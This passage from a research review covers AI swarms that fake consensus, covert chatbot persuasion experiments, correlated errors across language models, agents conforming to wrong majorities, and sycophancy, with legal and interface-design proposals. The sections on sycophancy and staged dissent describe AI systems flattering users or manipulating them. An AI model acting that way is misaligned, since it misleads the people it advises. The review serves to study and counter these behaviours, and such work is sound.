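Schroeder and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably keep swarms out, so most of their proposals aim to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to catch. Platforms would continuously look for accounts whose behaviour is too closely coordinated to be a coincidence, and outsiders would audit the results. Detectors would examine coordination instead of content, so nobody would have to decide which opinions were true.

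But campaigns by real people also produce sudden bursts of similar posts. Suppose 1% of suspicious clusters are swarms and the rest are genuine campaigns, and a detector flags 90% of the swarms and 5% of the genuine campaigns. Out of 10,000 clusters, it would flag 90 swarms and 495 genuine campaigns. About 85% of the flagged clusters would consist of real people, so a platform that deleted everything flagged would mostly silence genuine users.

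That is a reason to prefer milder responses. Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm and let users hide or downrank them. They also suggest that platforms discount fake engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue. Discounting fake engagement addresses synthetic consensus more directly, since likes and shares are among the main ways people judge what others think.

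Other proposals concern identity. Cryptographic credentials could let someone prove that an account belongs to a person without revealing which person. Schroeder and colleagues warn that such schemes could exclude the millions of people who lack identification, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

They also propose simulating swarms to test detectors, testing how persuasive new AI models are, and setting up an "AI Influence Observatory" where researchers and civil-society groups would share evidence. They consider answering swarms with defensive AI agents, even clearly labelled ones, perhaps the most dangerous proposal, because governments could use the agents to suppress dissent. Defensive agents could also worsen the problem by adding more machine voices to a discussion.

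### What field experiments have found

Outside the laboratory, attempts to influence people with machines have had small effects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

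Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force their users into a persuasive conversation.

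The stealth chatbot acted alone and hid its aim but not its identity. A swarm would consist of many agents that hide their identity, and it could raise a topic itself instead of waiting for the user to. But it couldn't make people pay attention either. Kalla's result suggests that the effect of a group chat in which participants must reply to three agents may shrink considerably once people are free to ignore them.

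*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) varied whether an account seemed human. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments by relatively inexperienced Reddit users. They gave some of them an award, a badge that costs a dollar and is visible to other users, and left the rest alone.

The award came from an account that either looked like an ordinary person's or introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". A short message praised the contribution's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the contribution had won a lottery. The two kinds of account and four messages, plus a group that received nothing, made nine conditions of about 270 contributions each.

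None of the eight awards made people more active over the next 12 hours. People who received a lottery award from a bot made fewer contributions than those who got no award (p = 0.027) and wrote less in total (p = 0.009). Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of tests but reported uncorrected p-values because the results surprised them. The usual correction for eight comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.006 for the strongest result. Neither drop meets that threshold, so both may be due to chance.

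It is also unclear whether the bot label caused the drop. Oda and colleagues report several awards that led to more activity than the bot's lottery award, but these do not include the same lottery message from an apparent human. People may have been discouraged to learn that their award was random.

Recipients were, however, more likely to send a private reply to the apparent human than to the bot, so at least some of them noticed who had given the award. Appearing human therefore helped an account start conversations, which a swarm would need to do to build relationships before trying to persuade anyone.

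However, the experiment doesn't test a machine majority. Each person received one award from one account, and only the recipient could see who had sent it, so onlookers couldn't count how many accounts approved. The award praised something the person had already written, so it gave them no opposing answer to adopt, and the researchers measured activity and tone instead of opinions. They also excluded political forums and contributions on sensitive topics. Even if a single compliment has no effect, twenty apparent humans who all disagree with someone in a political thread might have a large one.

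Bots that have small effects on individuals could still have larger effects on a community. Oda and colleagues cite work suggesting that hidden bots with a weak influence may spread a message further than pushy accounts, because they don't drive their followers away. This is hard to test on real users. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that they ran their experiment without participants' informed consent, and they consider collecting more data ethically problematic. An experiment that surrounded people with a false political majority would raise far more serious objections.

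### Would it help to tell people?

Labelling bots corrects one false belief, that the accounts belong to people. In easy line-judgement tasks, adults hardly yielded to robots but did yield to people, so a label might remove much of the pressure to conform when people can judge the answer for themselves. Oda and colleagues call for transparent labels partly because users react differently to bots and humans.

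AI labels seem to protect people less on questions of opinion. Participants in the experiments by Mitsui and Kawamura and by Song and colleagues knew they were dealing with AI, but the groups still influenced what they said. In Chen and colleagues' mixed groups, people adopted the agents' wording when there were many agents, even though they knew that any partner might be an AI. None of these experiments had a group that mistook the agents for people, so they can't show how much stronger the influence would have been without disclosure.

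Labelling an AI as an AI could even make it more persuasive, as it did in the experiments that Tomaino describes, where people argued back less against what they believed was an AI. If that result holds for groups, labelling five bots might make people less afraid of standing out but also less inclined to argue back.

Knowing that a machine is biased may not protect people either. *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) describes research in which people who recognised a chatbot's political bias were influenced as much as those who did not. The same research suggests that knowing more about AI in general may help.

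Bots can also have a useful influence when people know they are bots. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), groups of mostly five people spent ten minutes discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. A bot called Alex joined some of the groups and introduced arguments that nobody had mentioned. In some groups the bot appeared only as "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)", while in others its name identified it as an AI moderator or an AI participant. The bot broadened the range of arguments even when its name revealed that it was an AI. Operators therefore don't have to hide the bot to get this benefit, though a wider range of arguments doesn't mean that people changed their opinions.

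Labels also depend on operators obeying the rules. If only honest operators label their bots, users may assume that every unlabelled account is a person, which would make a hidden swarm more convincing. Warning people that any account might be a bot could instead make them too suspicious. Schroeder and colleagues expect such suspicion to reduce trust in real users and let people dismiss their opponents by calling them bots.

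In an earlier version of *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues proposed that companies disclose within 24 hours whether an account that interacts with users is human or automated. In the version published in *Science*, they instead propose that companies promptly disclose when they have flagged an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, with a process for correcting mistakes. The later proposal is closer to what a reader needs to know, which is whether the accounts are independent. Five accounts under one operator do not offer independent evidence, whether machines or paid humans write the posts, although five labelled bots from unrelated organisations might offer some.

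### Disclosure and manipulation law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An operator could therefore avoid the second duty by having an editor approve each post.

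The Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Both prohibitions apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Neither requires proof that the operator intended to distort anyone's behaviour.

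The harm test leaves out much of what conformity researchers study. Three robots that led a seven-year-old to misjudge a line would almost certainly not break the law, but a group of AI characters that pressed a child into dangerous behaviour might. It is hard to say when, between these extremes, several friendly machines that agree with one another begin to exploit a child's age.

The United States relies largely on state laws with narrower aims. California has banned undisclosed bots since July 2019, but only when the operator intends to mislead people about the bot's identity to sell something or influence a vote. A swarm of bots that promoted a view on vaccination, with no product or election involved, could fall outside this law.

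Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that it may be time for a break. Unlike the EU's rule, the California law doesn't generally ban exploiting children's age. New York has required similar reminders for AI companion users of all ages since November 2025.

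Maine's law, in force since September 2025, covers chatbots in trade and commerce that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they are human. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a consumer is dealing with generative AI if the consumer clearly asks, with stricter rules for some licensed professions. These state laws and the EU's disclosure rule concern whether a person knows she is dealing with a machine. They don't require an operator to reveal that the same party controls several machines.

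## Why do AI agents agree with one another and with the user?

AI agents that belong to unrelated companies may still not answer independently. Five of them may give the same answer because it is right, but they may also have learned the same mistake from similar training data, copied the agent that answered first, or deferred to the user. Shared mistakes, copying and deference all make five matching answers weaker evidence than five independent ones.

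### How many independent voices?

Statisticians can express this loss as an effective number of independent voices. Take n equally accurate agents whose errors have an average correlation of r. A correlation of 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they all fail on the same questions. Correlation multiplies the variance of the group's average error by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the n agents provide only as much information as

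n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For five agents with a correlation of 0.8, that is

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 5 / 4.2 ≈ 1.2

As the number of agents (n) grows, the effective number of independent agents approaches 1/r, which is 1.25 here, so a thousand of these agents would be little better than five of them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These figures exaggerate how much the models have in common, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had learned from entirely different sources.

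Researchers who score each answer as right or wrong avoid this problem. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%), and using up to 40 copies did not help. The copies could see the market price, but their errors had a correlation of about 0.6 even when they answered separately, so most of the overlap in errors came from the model itself.

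Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those shared answers were wrong. Nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be defensible readings.

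Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two replies was better. They tested five small open models, each with two prompts, and three much stronger models from different companies. The strong models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

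| Agents | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better answers. A majority of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of eleven strong and weak models had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time.

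### Why models share mistakes

Shared training data is the most obvious possible explanation, since all large models learn from much of the same internet. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

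Later training may add to the problem. Many developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that people or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues found that the correlation between copies rose after this step, from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Hossain and colleagues used a different training method on three small models and the correlation fell slightly, so not every kind of later training has this effect. Begin and colleagues' questions also targeted common misconceptions, which several models may have picked up from the same web pages.

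*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that such measurements depend on the definition of independence. Two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will appear to depend on each other even if neither influenced the other. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among strong models on their main test hardly changed. The reason for the agreement matters little to a user, because five matching answers are no safer than one if the question misleads every model.

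### Following the majority

Agents that see one another's answers can also conform. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (published in *Science Advances* in 2026), randomly gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it a list of the others' current opinions and asked which opinion it would support. The instructions did not tell the agents to agree.

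In 20 runs with 50 agents, groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement every time, after about ten updates per agent. Groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing an option followed the same curve, which physicists also use to describe magnets:

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the option's lead, its supporters minus its opponents as a share of the group. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The "majority force", β, measures how strongly the model follows the majority.

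Suppose 30 of 50 agents support option A, so its lead is 0.2 (60% minus 40%). With a majority force of 0.5, the next agent chooses A with a probability of 55%. That is below A's current share of 60%, so the lead tends to shrink. With a force of 3.75, the value used in the theoretical curve that matched GPT-4 Turbo, the probability is 82% and the lead tends to grow. Groups can move towards agreement only if the force is above 1.

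For most models, the tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew. The researchers estimate that full agreement becomes practically impossible beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit in groups of up to 1,000, the largest they tested. They compare these sizes with about 200, a common estimate of the limit for informal human groups. The comparison favours the agents, because each agent saw everyone's current opinion in a single list.

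In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) quotes De Marzo's warning that following a majority is only one part of coordination. The agents' task also had no wrong answer.

Bellina and colleagues tested whether AI models follow a majority that is wrong. They showed 12 open models images in which one of two lines, colours or boxes of dots matched a reference, and kept only the images that each model always judged correctly on its own. They then inserted as many as ten wrong answers into the prompt, presented as coming from other participants. Every model became more likely to answer wrongly, and some did so almost every time. In most models, conformity kept rising as the researchers added more answers, whereas in Asch's groups it levelled off at about three opponents.

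Like people, the models conformed more on harder images and less when some of the other participants answered correctly. Most also conformed more when told in the prompt that others would see their answer. This looks like normative influence, but a model has no reputation in the group to protect, so it may be reproducing how people behave in its training text.

### Groups that settle against their own leanings

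Models usually have leanings on real issues, which could protect a group from drifting. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran similar simulations with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They added the leaning to the formula as a term h:

P = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

When groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B started evenly split, they always came to favour gender self-identification over classification by biological sex. But when 45 of the 50 started in favour of classification by biological sex, nearly every group stayed on that side. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups ended up favouring renewable energy whatever the initial split.

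According to the formula, conformity can override even a strong leaning. Suppose each agent in a large group would choose its preferred side 70% of the time if the others were evenly split. With a majority force of 2, the group can still get stuck on the other side if too many agents start there. This can happen with leanings of up to about 74%, or up to about 98% if the force is 3.75. Models that follow majorities more closely therefore need much stronger leanings to avoid getting stuck.

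The researchers estimate that groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. On those pairs, a majority against the usual leaning would last if it formed. The percentages don't measure how likely such a majority is to form, since groups that start evenly split normally follow their leaning.

However, an attacker could create such a majority. In one simulation, the researchers took a group of 50 and added 35 agents that never changed their opinion. The group switched sides on the gender question and did not switch back after the 35 left. They report that fewer than 10% is enough on some topics, but this example needed far more.

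The study also uses "misaligned" in a weaker sense than is usual in AI safety. A group counts as misaligned if it settles against its own usual leaning, even when the choice is between cats and dogs. The study did not test whether agents that refuse dangerous requests when alone would accept them in a group.

### Who the peers are and what they answer

A majority's influence on a model also depends on who its members are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (September 2026) gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even arbitrary labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had this effect.

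The researchers then added a peer who gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiments such an ally greatly reduced conformity, but here the result depended on the ally's group:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A correct answer from an outsider therefore made the models more likely to follow their own group's mistake.

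In Soffer and colleagues' test, models followed wrong majorities labelled as AI assistants 17.4% of the time and those labelled as human 11.8% of the time. Bellina and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their models conformed less to "chatbots" than to unlabelled participants. The prompts may explain the difference. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it was an AI assistant, which made the other assistants its peers. In Bellina and colleagues' test, "chatbots" was one of a set of labels that included "scientists" and "kids", and it may have suggested unreliable sources.

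Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects. This matters for judging the earlier results because Bellina and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer, and the study of stuck groups used small Gemini and ChatGPT models with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

The best evidence on recent models comes from *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, October 2026), which tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times, which showed the words it favoured. It then chose between its favourite word and an alternative, first alone and then after up to ten supposed participants had all chosen the alternative.

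With ten participants, the models chose the alternative more often by:

- 49 percentage points if it was another word they had often used themselves
- 30 points if they had never used it but it meant much the same as their favourite
- 24 points if its meaning partly overlapped
- 0 points if it meant something quite different

Most of the effect was present with five participants. The models' shifts towards their own alternative words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

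Current models therefore still conform, but mainly when the group's answer is plausible, much as adults did with robots. Changing "relentless" to a near-synonym is not a mistake, so this experiment can't show how often recent models abandon a correct answer. The simulations of large populations used older or smaller models, so they need repeating.

### Deferring to the user

A sycophantic AI sacrifices accuracy to agree with or flatter the user. This is the reverse of conformity to a machine majority, in which the person yields to the machines.

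Researchers measure sycophancy in different ways, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several measures, including agreement with false claims, support for a user's political views and approval of a user's behaviour in personal conflicts.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran several of these tests on GPT-5.4-mini. With no special instructions, the model agreed with a user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time on questions about language technology. Instructions to put accuracy before agreement reduced this to 54.8%. A model that ignored the user's opinion would agree about half the time if users were evenly divided. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the model was right 59.6% of the time with no special instructions and 81.9%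 of the time when told to be accurate.

Deference becomes more misleading when several agents show it. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that her view is right. Each agent supports the view 95% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. One agent's support should raise her estimate only slightly, to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

Suppose a user thinks her answer has a 50% chance of being right, and she consults AI agents that each agree with her 95% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. Even if five such agents judged independently and all agreed with her, her estimate should rise only to 70%. But if she takes them for impartial advisers that are each right 80% of the time, she will put the odds in her favour at 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. An objection would be far more informative than an agreement. If one of these agents contradicted her,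 her estimate should fall from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

Conformity among the agents can make this worse. The first agent defers to the user, and the second then sees both the user's opinion and the first agent's support for it. By the fifth reply, the user faces a unanimous majority that began with her own opinion, and this may make her surer of it. In a study by Song and colleagues, participants' views became more extreme after they talked to agents that took their side, although those agents followed a script.

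### What sycophantic replies do to people's judgement

The most worrying results concern personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI for eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 1.04 points higher on being in the right and 0.49 points lower on willingness to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other experiment, which used hypothetical conflicts.

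In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) object that comparing two kinds of AI can't show whether people would be better off with no AI. They gave 1,500 people some of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting share prices or sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their decision either after talking to an AI or without doing so.

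The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet compared with no AI, it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. On tasks with a correct answer, it also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the AI to push people further apart.

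A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less than the ordinary chatbot did, but it did not push them further apart than having no AI did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, so only an unusual amount misleads them. In line with this, the ordinary chatbot brought frequent AI users closer together than it did other people.

The two sets of results may differ because they involve different types of problem. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the AI had the full problem and could add facts that the participant had missed. In a quarrel, it has only one side's account, so it has less to offer besides approval. If users do correct for flattery, they may find this harder with a group of AI agents, because they would have to allow for both deference and shared errors.

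Users don't seem to want more sycophancy than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, people rated the openly sycophantic assistants no higher than the ordinary one, though they rated the accuracy-first assistant as less respectful and less satisfying. The type of assistant had no detectable effect on how often people changed their opinions about policies such as a four-day week, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest effect.

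### Persuasion with a friendly voice

An AI can flatter people and still change their minds. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment from October, people in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model to hold one of these positions or gave it no position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. The analysis covered 616 people.

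When the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, people's opinions moved 0.96 points towards that view on an 11-point scale, compared with the control group. They moved 0.38 points the other way when it argued the opposite. When the model was not assigned a position, opinions still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Another AI model judged about nine in ten of the conversations to be sycophantic. People in these conversations felt the AI was closer to their views and found it more persuasive, but sycophancy did not predict how their opinions changed. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that people changed their opinions because of the model's arguments rather than its flattery, which affected how they experienced the conversation.

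The evidence for that separation is weaker than it looks. The researchers did not randomly assign sycophancy, and only about 40 conversations lacked it. The 95% interval for its effect on opinion runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.4 points, which doesn't rule out an effect as large as that of arguing that feminism had gone too far. Sycophancy should also push people with opposite views in opposite directions, so its effects could cancel out in an average. The researchers checked for this and found no sign that sycophancy strengthened people's initial views.

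The shift produced by the model with no assigned position is harder to dismiss, because the researchers randomly assigned people to that condition. Several copies of such a model could all sound agreeable while leaning the same way on the issue. The user might mistake their shared leaning for independent agreement, even though nobody had told the copies to persuade her.

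## How can a system of many agents be designed to inform people without pressing them?

Designers can't easily make agents independent, since even models from different companies share many mistakes. But designers can decide what a user sees, in what order, and how the agents respond when she objects. Researchers have tested a few of these choices with groups of agents. Much of the other advice is extrapolated from experiments with a single AI or with human groups.

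### Asking for the user's answer first

A system can ask the user for her own answer before it shows any advice. Deutsch and Gerard found that this sharply reduced conformity to human groups. The benefit is only inferred for AI panels, because Tsuchiya and Baba recorded a first answer from every participant and so had no comparison group that gave none.

The closest test with AI used a single adviser. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment with 199 people that compared ordinary AI explanations with three designs meant to make people think about them. These designs significantly reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the designs that best prevent overreliance.

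A recorded answer can also make people stick to a mistake, and people already ignore much of the correct advice they get from a single AI. The safest version is probably a private first answer that the user can freely change, like the answers written on throwaway sheets in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

### How many agents, and what they show first

The number of agents is one of the few design choices that have been tested directly. Tsuchiya and Baba found some benefit from three advisers but no reliable benefit from five. On the income task, people with three advisers felt less strongly that the decision was their own (3.14 on a scale from 0 to 6) than people with one (3.87) or five (4.21). That was the only reliable difference among ten questions on each of three tasks, so it may be due to chance.

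Tsuchiya and Baba recommend choosing a panel size by how many conflicting opinions users can handle. Agents can make the same errors, which is another reason to keep panels small.

The system can show the agents' reasons before it shows how many agree. Lee and Lee suggest delaying the display of agreement when a user's opinion or confidence is changing quickly, but they have not tested this. In Mishra and colleagues' car experiment, people who could see that the AI's verdicts agreed followed both wrong and correct advice more often, which gives the idea some support.

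Reasons can mislead people too. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), which summarises research on single AI systems, explanations can make people more likely to accept advice, whether it is correct or incorrect. Sources can help people reject wrong answers, and people rely less on an AI's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person. Putting the reasons first will therefore help most when the user can check them. A link to the relevant page of a medical guideline is more useful for checking than a fluent paragraph about the guideline.

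### Showing where the agreement comes from

Lee and Lee propose that a system should show whether its agents share tools, memory or search sources, and point out when several of them rely on the same evidence. This is also untested, but users need the information because unanimous advice is much weaker evidence when it comes from copies than from independent advisers. An "AI" label alone doesn't show which of the two they are getting.

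A label about independence could also mislead people if it listed only which companies made the models. A record of how often these particular agents had been wrong together would be more informative. Users might still ignore it, just as many of Asch's students went along with a group they suspected of copying.

Agents that change their answers raise a similar problem. When agents switched sides without explanation in Lee and Lee's experiment, some participants suspected that the agents were following the crowd or a script. Lee and Lee suggest a short record of why each agent changed its answer. If the only recorded reason is that two other agents disagreed, the user knows that the switch added no new evidence.

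### Adding a dissenter

Tsuchiya and Baba recommend highlighting minority views because a single dissenter made people less likely to follow a wrong majority. But a dissenter also made people less likely to follow a correct majority. Their figures for panels of three show when the benefit outweighs the harm.

Let q be the share of disagreements with the user in which the majority is right. Given how often people on the income task accepted correct advice and kept correct answers, their chance of ending with the right answer after a disagreement is

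unanimous panel: 0.90q + 0.21(1 − q)

one dissenter: 0.46q + 0.60(1 − q)

The two are equal when q is 0.47 on the income task, 0.59 on the reoffending task and 0.60 on the dating task. Adding a dissenter to a unanimous panel would therefore improve accuracy only if the panel were wrong in more than 40% to 53% of its disagreements with the user, depending on the task. If the panel were right in 88% of those disagreements, adding a dissenter would reduce accuracy on the income task from 82% to 48%.

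These estimates assume that people would react to a planted dissenter as they did to the real ones, which tended to appear on harder cases. Even so, the estimates are a reason not to add disagreement to every panel. Dissent is useful evidence when an agent has examined the case and reached a different answer. An agent told to disagree will object as often when the majority is right as when it is wrong, and it may have to invent its reasons.

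Staged dissent can also be abused. Lee and Lee warn that a system could appear balanced while using an obviously extreme opponent to provoke users into defending the belief it is meant to promote. A more honest design would label the agent as instructed to argue the other side, let it list objections, and leave it out of the count of agents on each side.

Real disagreement can also be hard to use, since advice from panels that split 3–2 did not improve accuracy. For such cases, Tsuchiya and Baba suggest showing the reasons side by side, or having the AIs debate first and giving the user a summary of the arguments for and against. They did not test either idea, and note that too much filtering could hide disagreements the user should see.

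### Devil's advocates in human groups

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured view, whatever her own opinion. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave this role to GPT-3.5. In 120 groups of two or three, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a separate prediction model. The devil's advocate opposed either the model's advice or the group's majority view. In some groups it raised objections only at the start, and in others it replied during the discussion when somebody gave a reason for the side it opposed.

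Of the four versions, only the one that joined the discussion and opposed the prediction model made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate (p = 0.047). That result would not remain significant after correcting for the four comparisons, so it needs to be replicated. Arguing against the group's majority had no significant effect.

The prediction model was also weak. The researchers had deliberately trained it on biased data, and it was right in only about 56% of the cases in the experiment. An agent that opposes such a model will often be correct, but if the model were right 90% of the time, the same agent would argue for the wrong answer in nine cases out of ten.

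An AI can also help a group without taking a fixed side. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three strangers tried to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each person had some facts that the others lacked, and each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or suggest an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It was not given the candidates' ratings or told who was best.

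All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with AI help, compared with 32.6% of those without. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, people shared more of the private facts about the best candidate (2.3 out of 6, compared with 1.7), and they liked the AI better.

Some of the improvement may come from more agreement rather than better judgement. Groups with AI help had more than four times the odds of voting unanimously. The researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, so a two-to-one vote for that candidate counted as a failure. Comparing individual votes would show how much people's judgement improved. The three kinds of message were also tested only together, so it is unclear whether the devil's advocate contributed anything. But the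 AI had no vote and no answer of its own, so people had little to conform to.

Counterarguments from an AI may change how people feel about a discussion more than what they decide. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose preferred option differed from the seniors'. The seniors decided whether the junior got a bonus. When the AI posted its own counterarguments, juniors were 1.17 points more satisfied with the outcome on a seven-point scale.

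In another version, the AI also reworded the junior's private messages and posted them as its own, to hide who had objected. The juniors' sense of psychological safety fell by 1.40 points in this version. Some were discouraged when the group disregarded their opinions, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across the experiment, the final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. The result suggests that people can take a person's objection less seriously when a machine delivers it, though only about a dozen juniors tried each version of the AI.

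### Agents that ask questions

An AI that asks a question gives the user something to think about without giving her an answer to copy. In the MIT Media Lab study *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. They recognised flawed reasoning more often when the AI turned its explanation into a question than when it gave a recommendation with an ordinary explanation. People given questions also did better than people who had no AI, and they were keener to check other sources.

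In *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from an AI reduced people's trust in the system (p = 0.032) but hardly changed how accurate they thought it was. People also found the system less complex after answering the questions. Whether lower trust is good depends on how often the AI is right. Microsoft's design guidance, *AI-framed questioning*, recommends questions to reduce overreliance but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with the system's users.

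Researchers have mostly studied one AI asking questions, but a group of agents might use questions to press people. A question such as "Have you noticed that he has no previous convictions?" suggests an answer. If five agents ask questions that suggest the same answer, the user can count them as easily as five verdicts.

### Giving way to reasons

The hardest part of the design is deciding how the agents should respond when the user objects. Agents that give way whenever she disagrees will flatter her, but if they never give way, she faces a majority she cannot move, however good her argument.

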